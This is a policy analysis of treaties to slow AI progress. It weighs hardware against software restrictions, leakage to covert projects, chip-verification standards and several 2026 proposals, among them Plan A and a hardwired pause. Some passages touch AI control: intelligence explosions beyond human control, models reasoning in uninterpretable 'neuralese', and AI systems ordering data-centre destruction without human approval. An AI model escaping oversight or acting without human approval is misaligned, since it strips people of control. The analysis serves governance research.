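The hardware estimates are closer together. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The gains were uneven, at 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A treaty that froze chip designs just before such a switch would hold back much more computing power than one that froze them just after it.

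Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year. Dividing by 1.49, the yearly growth in computing power per dollar, gives 1.68-fold growth in spending, a rough substitute for growth in the number of chips. For the largest AI supercomputers, BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the number of chips and the performance of each chip are both growing 1.6-fold a year.

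Peak speed may understate how much chips are improving for AI systems that work through long tasks. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run such systems grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The index behind this comparison also accounts for memory and connections between chips. If the main danger came from running huge numbers of AI systems rather than training a larger one, unrestricted chip research could reach the limit sooner than the illustration suggests.

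If software improves tenfold a year, chip performance 1.49-fold and chip numbers 1.68-fold, annual log growth without a treaty rises from 1.90 to 3.22, and AI would close the 100-fold gap in about 17 months. Under a treaty, a leak of 10% of software progress would contribute 0.23 and unrestricted chip research 0.40, which together would close the gap in less than ten years. Chip research could continue unrestricted only if less than 3% of software progress leaked, and it is hard to imagine inspectors achieving that. A treaty planner who finds Epoch AI's tenfold guess more credible than the threefold estimates should want a rule on hardware research even if the software rule works fairly well.

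Hardware growth may also slow without a treaty. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that yearly growth in AI computing power will fall from about 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because there are too few EUV machines. If so, hardware rules would prevent less growth than current trends imply, and the treaty would depend more on the software rule.

### Why average leakage is a poor guide

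Suppose a government thinks that 10% and 50% leakage are equally likely. With the original threefold software rate and all hardware progress stopped, the treaty would last about 42 years at 10% leakage and eight at 50%, so the government would have a one-in-two chance of falling short of the ten years it needs. Using the average leakage of 30% hides this risk, because it gives 14 years. Averaging the two delays gives 25 years, which is even more misleading because extra decades at 10% leakage can't make up for falling two years short at 50%.

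Uncertainty about the speed of software progress adds to the problem. The table shows how many years AI would take to close a 100-fold gap if hardware progress stopped. The figures in brackets instead assume that chip performance keeps growing 1.35-fold a year while the number of chips stays constant.

| Untreated software growth | 10% leaks | 30% leaks | 50% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 66 (12) | 22 (9.1) | 13 (7.1) |
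| 3-fold a year | 42 (11) | 14 (7.3) | 8.4 (5.4) |
| 10-fold a year | 20 (8.7) | 6.7 (4.6) | 4.0 (3.2) |

Six of the nine cases last ten years if hardware progress stops, but only two do if chip research continues. Giving every case the same weight is arbitrary, but the comparison shows why a government might want a hardware research rule even if its best guess about software leakage implies that it doesn't need one. The hardware rule would insure against the software rule performing worse than expected.

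A government could decide in advance what risk of failure it would accept, then design the treaty around a bad case instead of the average. If it wanted a 90% chance of getting ten years, it would need to be 90% sure that leakage was below the threshold for ten years. Better inspections would help even if they didn't reduce leakage. If inspectors established that leakage was between 25% and 35%, the average would still be 30%, but at the threefold rate the treaty would last between 12 and 17 years.

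### When a shortage of chips slows software too

The calculation so far treats software and hardware as independent, but researchers need chips to test new methods, so freezing hardware should slow software as well. Whitfill and colleagues studied how strong this effect might be when AI companies run short of computing power, and the same reasoning applies to a treaty.

Their model assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to how much computing power researchers use for experiments. New ideas also get harder to find as the field advances. If computing power grows steadily, the model eventually settles into a state where software efficiency grows in proportion to it. Past trends then give a simple rule:

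future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth).

In this model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. Stopping it completely would eventually stop progress.

To test part of the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Models in the same family use nearly the same training methods but different amounts of computation. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training computation in roughly a straight line, as the theory predicts, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

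They then applied the rule to OpenAI. They reconstructed its spending on research and training from 2018 to 2025 and combined this with the company's own projections to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under the old trend, 2029 would be the year an AI system could complete month-long tasks half the time, but with the slowdown this would happen in 2033. A system that completes them 80% of the time would come seven years later than under the old trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows.

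The levelling off could make the delays even longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. But they tested only two model families and do not consider the evidence decisive.

The model also leaves out researchers. In a version that includes them, halving the growth of computing power cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The paper doesn't calculate the more extreme case of a complete freeze. Using its numbers, with staff still growing 1.6-fold a year, software progress under a freeze would eventually slow to 0.30 a year even without a software rule. AI would then take about 15 years to close a 100-fold gap. If that were right, a strict freeze on computing power could gain ten years by itself.

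There are reasons to doubt such a favourable result. Josephson tested three improvements that work at small scale and found that together they made training about 3.5 times more efficient. Gains like these could continue with a fixed number of chips. He also points to DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developers had limited access to the best chips. Its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million on more powerful chips. However, most of DeepSeek's important methods work best at large scale, so a much smaller project would have gained less from them. Josephson concludes that hardware limits would slow software progress but probably not stop it.

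AI systems that do research could weaken the effect further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models what happens if the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed while AI takes over more of the work. Progress accelerates by itself only if two conditions hold. The range of research tasks AI can do must grow fast enough that human work doesn't limit the pace. AI must also get more research out of each chip, so that the fixed supply can support a growing number of automated researchers.

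The paper expresses each condition as a rate of return, which has to be above 1. The return for new research abilities is 3.45, but its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At that return, doubling all the research done so far would make each chip about 2.1 times as productive, barely enough to keep progress accelerating. Progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs. This share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

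The 49% figure is a strong reason not to rely on a hardware freeze to slow software research. It is not the chance that a treaty would fail, because the model has no software rule and covers only the chips that run automated researchers. It leaves out shortages of chips for experiments or training, which are central to Whitfill and colleagues' argument. If automated research did become self-sustaining, the software growth rate would rise during the treaty, and a level of leakage that was safe in the first year might not be safe in the fifth.

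### Covert projects and sudden breakthroughs

The formula also assumes that leaked progress reaches the developer with the most computing power. This is reasonable if a declared laboratory slips a forbidden method into a large permitted training run, but a covert project would usually have far fewer chips and would have to make up the difference.

If a covert project has a hundredth of the leader's computing power, it must close a 10,000-fold gap to reach the dangerous level, compared with a 100-fold gap for the leader. At 50% leakage and the threefold software rate, this would take the covert project about 17 years and the leader eight. At the tenfold rate, it would take the covert project only eight years. Stealing a leading model could also remove much of the handicap at once. The handicap therefore adds safety only if laboratories protect their models and inspectors keep hidden stocks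 of chips small.

Small projects may also benefit less from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for very small training runs, of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress made software perhaps 20 times more efficient. That is about 1.35-fold a year, far below the threefold rate. Even a single H100 can do much larger runs, so the estimate suggests that a real covert project's software would improve more slowly than threefold a year, but not how much more slowly.

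Sudden breakthroughs are harder to include in the formula because progress does not arrive in equal yearly amounts. A new method that matched the sevenfold gain estimated for the transformer would cut the original log gap of 4.6 by 1.95. With hardware frozen and software growing threefold a year, the time remaining at the start of the treaty would fall from 42 years to 24 at 10% leakage, and from over eight years to under five at 50%. Josephson puts the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold for large models. A 50-fold gain would leave a twofold gap, which would last about 15 months at 50% leakage.

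Treaty planners could set aside part of the gap for one such breakthrough. Reserving enough for a sevenfold gain lowers the ten-year limit from 0.46 to 0.27. In the original illustration, 10% software leakage and unrestricted chip research added up to 0.41, which would exceed the new limit. If all hardware progress stopped, up to 24% of software progress could leak without exceeding it. Planners who take the risk of a software breakthrough seriously therefore have a further reason to restrict chip research.

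### Buying a safety margin

Governments can compensate for uncertain verification by making the treaty stricter than their best estimate requires. The table shows how much extra time each of three measures provides. It uses the original rates and assumes that all hardware progress stops once the treaty starts and that the leading training run shrinks in proportion to the number of chips or the permitted limit.

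| Measure | Extra years at 10% leakage | Extra years at 50% leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the number of AI chips | 6 | 1.3 |
| Cut the largest permitted training run tenfold | 21 | 4 |
| Start the treaty a year earlier | 17 | 3.5 |

Each measure provides five times as much time at 10% leakage as at 50%. These margins are therefore least effective when verification is poor, which is when a treaty needs them most. Reducing leakage from 50% to 25% would double the time, adding more than eight years in the original example.

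A treaty could slow AI development by reducing the number of chips in use. Halving the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 would have meant removing about 11 million H100 equivalents, which would cost roughly $125 billion to replace at the average price per unit of computing power in late 2025. Many of the chips belong to companies and institutions that don't develop leading models, so the cut would affect ordinary AI services too. Governments could store the chips instead of destroying them, but a country that left the treaty could quickly bring them back into use.

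**Lower limits.** Lowering the limit on training run size would add no cost for chips, but inspectors would have to watch more data centres and more legitimate researchers. The extra years in the table are also optimistic, because developers could keep improving models they had already trained. The remaining gap might therefore be nearer 100-fold than 1,000-fold.

Starting a treaty a year earlier gains a lot of time because it avoids a year of unrestricted growth. But governments would have to act with less evidence that AI is dangerous, and safety researchers would spend the treaty studying weaker systems. Some of what they learned might not apply to more capable ones.

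All three measures would delay benefits as well as dangers. If better algorithms would have kept cutting the cost of AI threefold a year, then after two years without that progress, users would be paying nine times what the same results would have cost without a treaty. Some useful medical or scientific systems might not exist at all. A government that considers the danger small, or expects to need only a few extra years, could reasonably decide that a large margin is not worth the lost benefits.

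Stricter limits can also make cheating more attractive. Suppose a covert project starts with a hundredth of the effective compute of the leading lawful project, and the natural logarithm of its effective compute grows by 0.55 a year. If the figure for lawful projects is 0.41, the covert project needs about 33 years to catch up. If the treaty holds lawful projects to 0.11, the covert project needs about ten years. A very strict treaty therefore needs stronger measures to detect and deter covert projects than a moderate one.

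Governments could reduce some of these costs by starting with strict rules and relaxing them as inspections prove reliable. Suppose they stop all hardware progress at first, and after three years conclude that only 10% of software progress is evading the rules. They would have used 0.33 of the original 4.6, so effective compute could grow by 0.61 a year for the remaining seven years. That would allow unrestricted chip research and growth of about 22% a year in the number of chips.

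If leakage turned out to be 50%, the treaty's parties would have to reduce it to about 38% to last the remaining seven years. If they had allowed chip research from the beginning, they would have to stop it and reduce software leakage to 27%. Starting with strict rules leaves them more room to correct a mistake, especially since engineers can't unlearn three years of chip research.

Staged relaxation demands the greatest sacrifice at the beginning, when governments trust one another least. Companies waiting to resume work would press inspectors to approve the next stage, and a country planning to cheat could behave well until the rules became looser. Inspectors also can't measure leakage directly. Practice exercises show how often they find a hidden team, but not how much the teams they miss have learned. Governments would have to rely on indirect evidence when deciding whether to relax the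 rules, so they should begin with steps that are easy to reverse, such as lending stored chips to monitored data centres, before permitting research whose results they couldn't take back.

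## Treaty proposals that slow hardware, software or both

Governments that wanted to start with strict rules would still have to choose what to restrict. MIRI's draft would restrict hardware research, software research and large training runs together. Other proposals from 2026 would each let something keep growing: total computing power, software efficiency, or the supply of chips that run existing models. That choice affects what inspectors have to find and what happens if they find less than the treaty's designers expected.

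### A halt on both kinds of research

MIRI's draft treaty would require more of governments than the other proposals. Inspectors would have to verify the research restrictions, the limits on training runs and the location of nearly all AI chips. Scher and colleagues justify these demands by the size of the danger, asking how governments should respond even if the chance of human extinction were "only" 10%.

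These rules partly back one another up. If inspectors overlook a team with a better training method, the team still can't legally use it on a large cluster. If inspectors lose track of what a fab is making, governments can close the fab. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could completely stop the production of new AI chips, because so few companies can make them. For example, no other company can match TSMC's advanced packaging in scale or yield.

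Research on small servers has no equally simple fallback, since lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters would mean monitoring many more offices and homes. A full halt also gives up the most benefits, so it needs the most political support.

### Plan A: slower software and more computing power

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, in which most progress comes from more computing power while governments hold back software. Its scenario also lists a full halt, called Plan S, as an option, and one author told a reader that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

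In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that tests the plan, the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Companies could still look for new algorithms but would have to publish them. The Consortium, the plan's group of member countries, would decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use.

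Inspectors would therefore need to know where the chips were and which methods companies ran on them, and would spend little effort searching for secret ideas. According to Astral Codex Ten, owners would move their chips to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other side would check the monitoring equipment. That equipment would take one or two years to develop.

Plan A appears to leave chip research unrestricted. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the main critique of the plan, mentions no limits on this research and says that if the deal broke down, China would most likely have reached the frontier of chip technology by then. The scenario's growth figures are for total computing power, so better chips could supply part of the increase.

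If inspectors missed more chips than expected, publishing the research would make the consequences worse, because a covert project could use all the latest methods. One of the plan's authors estimates that covert projects would have access to about 38% of all progress under full openness, compared with 7% under strict secrecy.

Growth in computing power also makes the inspectors' task harder every year. Suppose they want to keep hidden computing power below a fixed amount, equal to 0.1% of the world's total when the treaty starts. Once the total has grown 100-fold, they have to account for all but 0.001% of it, and once it has grown 10,000-fold, all but 0.00001%.

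One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted penalties for spreading new methods. A member of the project replied that penalties would restrict speech and make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another reader argued that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which is close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues calculated. Neither figure rules out an entirely different approach to AI.

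### Why more chips make a breakdown more dangerous

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes a different objection. Plan A is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that people lose control of the process. Davidson argues that the plan would build up a stock of chips, which he compares to dry tinder because they could make such an explosion much faster if the deal collapsed.

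In the scenario, computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, which is roughly 100-fold in three years. Growth continues at that pace for another year and then slows to about 1.6-fold a year, adding a further 80-fold or so by 2040, which Forethought rounds to 100-fold. The total increase is about 10,000-fold. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so

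speed-up = 5 raised to the power log₁₀(growth in computing power).

If each tenfold increase gives a factor of 5, a 100-fold increase gives 5 × 5 = 25, and a 10,000-fold increase gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, which Davidson rounds to "~600x". The table shows the results for an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year, using 5 as well as 3.5 and 8, the ends of the project's 80% range for the effect of a tenfold change.

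| Date of breakdown | Growth in computing power | If each tenfold increase speeds it up 3.5 times | 5 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 30 days | 15 days | 6 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 2.4 days | 14 hours | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 should not be taken literally. They extrapolate a relationship estimated for tenfold changes to a range a thousand times wider, and some experiments take time no matter how many chips are available. But even in the slowest case for 2033, governments would have only a month to respond.

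Software would add to the problem, because a country that left the deal could immediately use all the published methods that the Consortium had banned. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also acquire enough chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion. Any of them might then start one out of fear that another would do so first.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without a treaty. Davidson says if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

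*Agreements Have a Clock* comes to a similar conclusion by considering a country deciding whether to stay in the deal. An agreement holds only while each side has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. The more chips a country has during a pause, the sooner it could reach the paused frontier if it cheated, even if its AI was no closer to begin with. The time to respond therefore shrinks as countries add chips, even if everyone obeys the rules.

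*AI breakout time* proposes designing a pause around the time a country would need to reach a forbidden capability after breaking the rules. It cites the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement as a precedent. Negotiators would estimate the breakout time, then set limits that gave other countries time to react. Such a treaty could not let computing power grow 100-fold in three years unless something else slowed the cheating country by as much.

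### The threat to destroy data centres

Plan A would make the extra chips easy to destroy. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would run only while they received encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada, and they would depend on messages from the United States. If either side broke the deal, the other could stop the messages and destroy the data centres. Each country would also keep a smaller store of chips outside this arrangement.

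Davidson sees three difficulties. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, and by then the explosion could be over or the violator could have copied its models elsewhere. The violator might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism in advance or sent troops to defend its data centres.

He worries most that governments would decide not to carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, destroying the data centres would cost both countries enormous sums and would not erase America's lead in software. It could even leave China relatively weaker. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35%. In the protected stores, which match the shares before the deal, China has 8% and the United States has 80%. Carrying out the threat would therefore take the United States from less than twice China's computing power to ten times as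 much.

Fabs would also have to be destroyed, because otherwise the violator could soon replace its chips. So would the robots that could rebuild the fabs. By that stage of the scenario, Davidson writes, this would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He suggests that AI systems could make the decision without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would be disastrous. If such a system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, it would have almost a 10% chance of destroying the data centres by mistake within ten years.

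Shutdown controls also face political objections. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) opposed earlier proposals for American controls on exported chips. It argued that the controls would make the chips more expensive and less competitive, and that American policymakers would be outraged if another government did the same to them. Plan A treats both countries alike, but it would require each to accept the kind of foreign control that the Center for Data Innovation expected Americans to reject.

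One Plan A author estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously weaken in its first ten years. He considers this a bigger risk than covert projects, so the plan depends heavily on a threat that governments might not carry out.

### Freezing chips while software advances slowly

Davidson instead proposes banning additional computing power and new fabs, while letting AI improve slowly through software. If the deal broke down, countries would not have a huge new stock of chips to speed up the race. He does not mention chip research, but his plan would need a rule on it if governments wanted to stop one another from stockpiling chip designs to use after a breakdown.

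The main drawback is that the resulting AI might be harder to oversee. With few chips, developers might have to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that nobody can easily interpret, instead of very large models that reason in words people can read. Davidson accepts that easier oversight is an important advantage of Plan A, but replies that researchers will have to learn to control models that reason in neuralese eventually, and that less capable AI with readable reasoning could help them do it.

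The other large drawback is that software is more likely than hardware to leak to covert projects. Davidson suggests improving computer security and favoring methods that work only at large scale. Developers could also design their software and chips to fit each other so closely that the software would run very inefficiently on other chips. These measures would slow a small team more than they would slow a government with tens of thousands of hidden chips.

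Inspectors could check the hardware half of this plan fairly easily by looking for new data centres and fabs. The software half would be much harder to check. Researchers' estimates of today's rate of software progress differ so widely that a treaty body would struggle to tell a permitted 1.6-fold yearly gain from a threefold one.

Davidson is unsure whether it is safer to expand hardware or software, and suspects that the AI Futures Project is unsure too. He remains sympathetic to Plan A but leans towards starting with software. He also worries that under Plan A, China would nearly catch up in computing power and fully catch up in algorithms, leaving it much stronger if the deal collapsed. He considers this a smaller risk than losing control of AI.

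### Restricting only the supply of chips

A simpler variant would heavily restrict the supply of chips but set no separate limit on algorithms. A staff member at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, calls this variant "Plan A*" and ranks it among about five plans that can compete with Plan A. He had worked on the Plan A scenario for many months. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, he wrote that Plan A* would gain 15 to 30 years "in many worlds", but he gave no calculation.

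A 100-fold gap would take 15 years to close if software efficiency grew 1.36-fold a year, and 30 years if it grew 1.17-fold a year. At threefold annual growth, it would close in about four years. The claim therefore requires the shortage of chips to slow software research a great deal.

Two models give some support to the lower end. The model by Whitfill and colleagues implies a delay of about 15 years under a complete freeze on computing power. In one run of the Plan A team's forecasting model, AI that can fully automate programming arrives in 2039 instead of 2030 if computing power for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027. The step from there to superintelligence then takes more than five years instead of 1.33, for a total delay of at least 13 years. This result depends heavily on the date of the freeze, and both models assume that growth stops completely. A delay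 of 30 years would need a stronger effect than either model shows.

Others also prefer to target chips. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that only a hardware moratorium can address the risk, because hardware is the one physical choke point and other safety measures fail once developers release capable models openly. In his opinion piece *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger of the University of Montreal argues that governments should stop AI by targeting chips.

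Inspectors would have an easier job because they could ignore almost all software research. If they missed some chips, a covert team could use every new algorithm that others published, as under Plan A. But the world's stock of chips would be far smaller, so a violator would have less hardware to work with.

### Chips that run models but can't train them

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Under this pause, fabs would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but restrict some of the operations that training requires. One version would build an approved model permanently into the chip's circuits. Nautilus interviewed two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and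 the philosopher Wesley Holliday, for *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen explain the proposal in a Project Syndicate article, available in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* and in English from Mint. They estimate that the pause could last a decade or more. As inference-only chips became plentiful, governments would retire the older chips, so a country that left the agreement would have few chips it could use in a new AI race.

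The article proposes no ban on research into algorithms. Scientists could use training-capable chips inside internationally governed "scientific preserves", provided they declared their work and kept it transparent. Some chip research would have to continue, since engineers would be designing new inference-only chips. Much of what they learned about memory, packaging and manufacturing would also help in making chips for training.

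The three authors concede that nobody may be able to detect a small model trained on a single computer. But they argue that going significantly beyond current frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the owner would have to convince the world that all those chips were doing something else. Fithian told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and that expensive chips leave a paper trail because American businesses deduct them from their taxes.

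This argument weakens as algorithms improve, which is why, according to the paper, the length of the pause depends on gains in training efficiency. The table shows how many chips of the same kind a secret project would need to match a five-month run on 100,000 chips.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | At the start | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | 100,000 | 22,000 | 5,000 |
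| 2-fold | 100,000 | 3,100 | 98 |
| 3-fold | 100,000 | 412 | 2 |

A project would need ten times these numbers to reach ten times Astra's effective compute. The bottom row is an extreme case, because a pause would also limit the experiments that produce better algorithms. Even so, a treaty that is easy to verify in its first year might become impossible to verify by its tenth unless software progress slows a lot.

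The transition is another weak point, since countries would still own millions of chips that can train AI models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines whether inspectors could confirm that these chips were only running models, not training them. The author would be confident of a substantial slowdown only if inspectors could account for more than 95% of the chips' computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of the capacity for hidden messages remained. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

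Under a 95% standard, a site with 100,000 chips could leave the equivalent of 5,000 unexplained. At the start of a pause, 5,000 chips would be far too few to match Astra in five months. After ten years of slow software progress they would be enough, so governments would need to have retired most of the old chips by then.

The Mint article adds that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently thorough census of existing chips, and that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolies. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. The paper considers only a case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can verify that the other is pausing too.

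### Which designs governments could change later

Davidson's main reason for starting with software is that governments will learn as they go. They might discover that they can detect violations within hours, or that covert projects are much more common than they thought. If they have frozen hardware, they can respond to good news by building more chips, but if they have already built the chips and inspections turn out to work badly, they have to destroy valuable data centres and fabs.

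| Design | If inspections work better than expected | If inspectors see too little |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Permit larger training runs, then more research | Lower the limit for unmonitored clusters |
| Plan A | Approve methods that researchers have already published | Store or destroy chips and fabs that the economy uses |
| Davidson's alternative | Build more chips | Slow new software research, but known methods remain |
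| Restricted chip supply | Build more chips | Add a rule on software research, but known methods remain |
| Hardwired pause | Resume making training chips | Retire old chips faster and restrict software research |

Davidson is right that adding chips is easier than removing them, but he gives too little weight to training methods, which governments can't take back. Suppose governments discover after three years that covert teams have learned everything the permitted laboratories know. If software efficiency grew 1.6-fold a year, these methods would have made training about four times more efficient. Under Plan A, computing power would have grown more than 100-fold over the same three years, and anyone could also read the banned methods that had been published.

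The permanent loss under Davidson's alternative is therefore likely to be smaller than the temporary build-up under Plan A, provided that governments can hold software to a slow rate. If software improved tenfold a year instead, three years would bring a 1,000-fold gain that no treaty could reverse. His case for keeping options open therefore depends on verifying software research, which is harder to verify than hardware research.

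A halt on both is the easiest to loosen, because governments could release stored chips or approve a few methods at a time. It leaves the least room for further limits but would also need the fewest. The hardwired pause is slower to loosen because fabs would have to start making training chips again. That delay would be useful if a country suddenly left the treaty, since its inference-only chips would be little help in training a new model. Its fabs could still return to an old design fairly quickly, so other countries would need to monitor them throughout the pause.

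The timing of a halt also affects whether governments can achieve it. *We need a hardware moratorium now* warns that the economic and political difficulty of stopping grows exponentially and could become too great within a few years. A country that tried Plan A first and sought a freeze later would face opposition from a much larger industry.

### Opponents of any slowdown

Some critics oppose slowing AI at all. At a conference in San Francisco in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive argued against slowing AI development and told developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest, but people without one also worry about losing medical and economic benefits. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, dismiss the idea that superintelligence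 would inevitably destroy humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that his group is "not exactly de-growthers" and wants to avoid the risks in order to enjoy the growth. People who think the risks are small have little reason to delay the benefits to avoid them.

Other critics think governments and companies have too much at stake to agree. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors in such projects are counting on fast progress. The paper also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called for a slower pace, considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely. In response to the critics, it cites the missile inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1987, although missiles did not bring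 in private revenue.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* falls between the two. It is fairly pessimistic about restraint in practice, especially between countries, but argues that political will could change dramatically once AI begins to transform the world. At least for declared sites, the AI Frontiers proposal to put inspectors inside laboratories is a more direct answer to critics who say that verification technology isn't ready.

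ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead over China but probably not eliminate it. In the United States, opponents of a slowdown often argue instead that China would take the lead. The article estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies advanced more slowly or released models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

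That conclusion supports a unilateral slowdown more than a treaty. If the United States can slow down alone and stay ahead, it needs China's consent less. But it could then slow down only as much as its lead allowed, and a lead of about half a year is far shorter than the ten years or more that most of these proposals aim for.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress and their colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the downsides, partly because governments might regulate badly. They propose setting thresholds in advance for dangerous levels of automated research. If AI crossed one, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The paper also recommends that governments develop verification technology and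 prepare for diplomacy now, in case an agreement becomes necessary. This is sensible under uncertainty, but it doesn't settle whether to restrict hardware research.

### The position of the American and Chinese governments

None of these proposals has official backing. Nautilus reported in late 2026 that both the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Limits on chip or algorithm research would go well beyond the general restraint they have already rejected.

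Pressure on the American government has grown. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. President Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*.

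Supporters have therefore looked for steps that don't need a treaty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes US rules that would limit how much computing power companies use to develop frontier models. Companies could use the rest to serve customers or study safety. AI Futures Project wants these rules to become international as early as possible. The US rules would give inspectors practice in checking how laboratories use their chips, but would not test whether inspectors could find an AI project that a foreign government was trying to hide.
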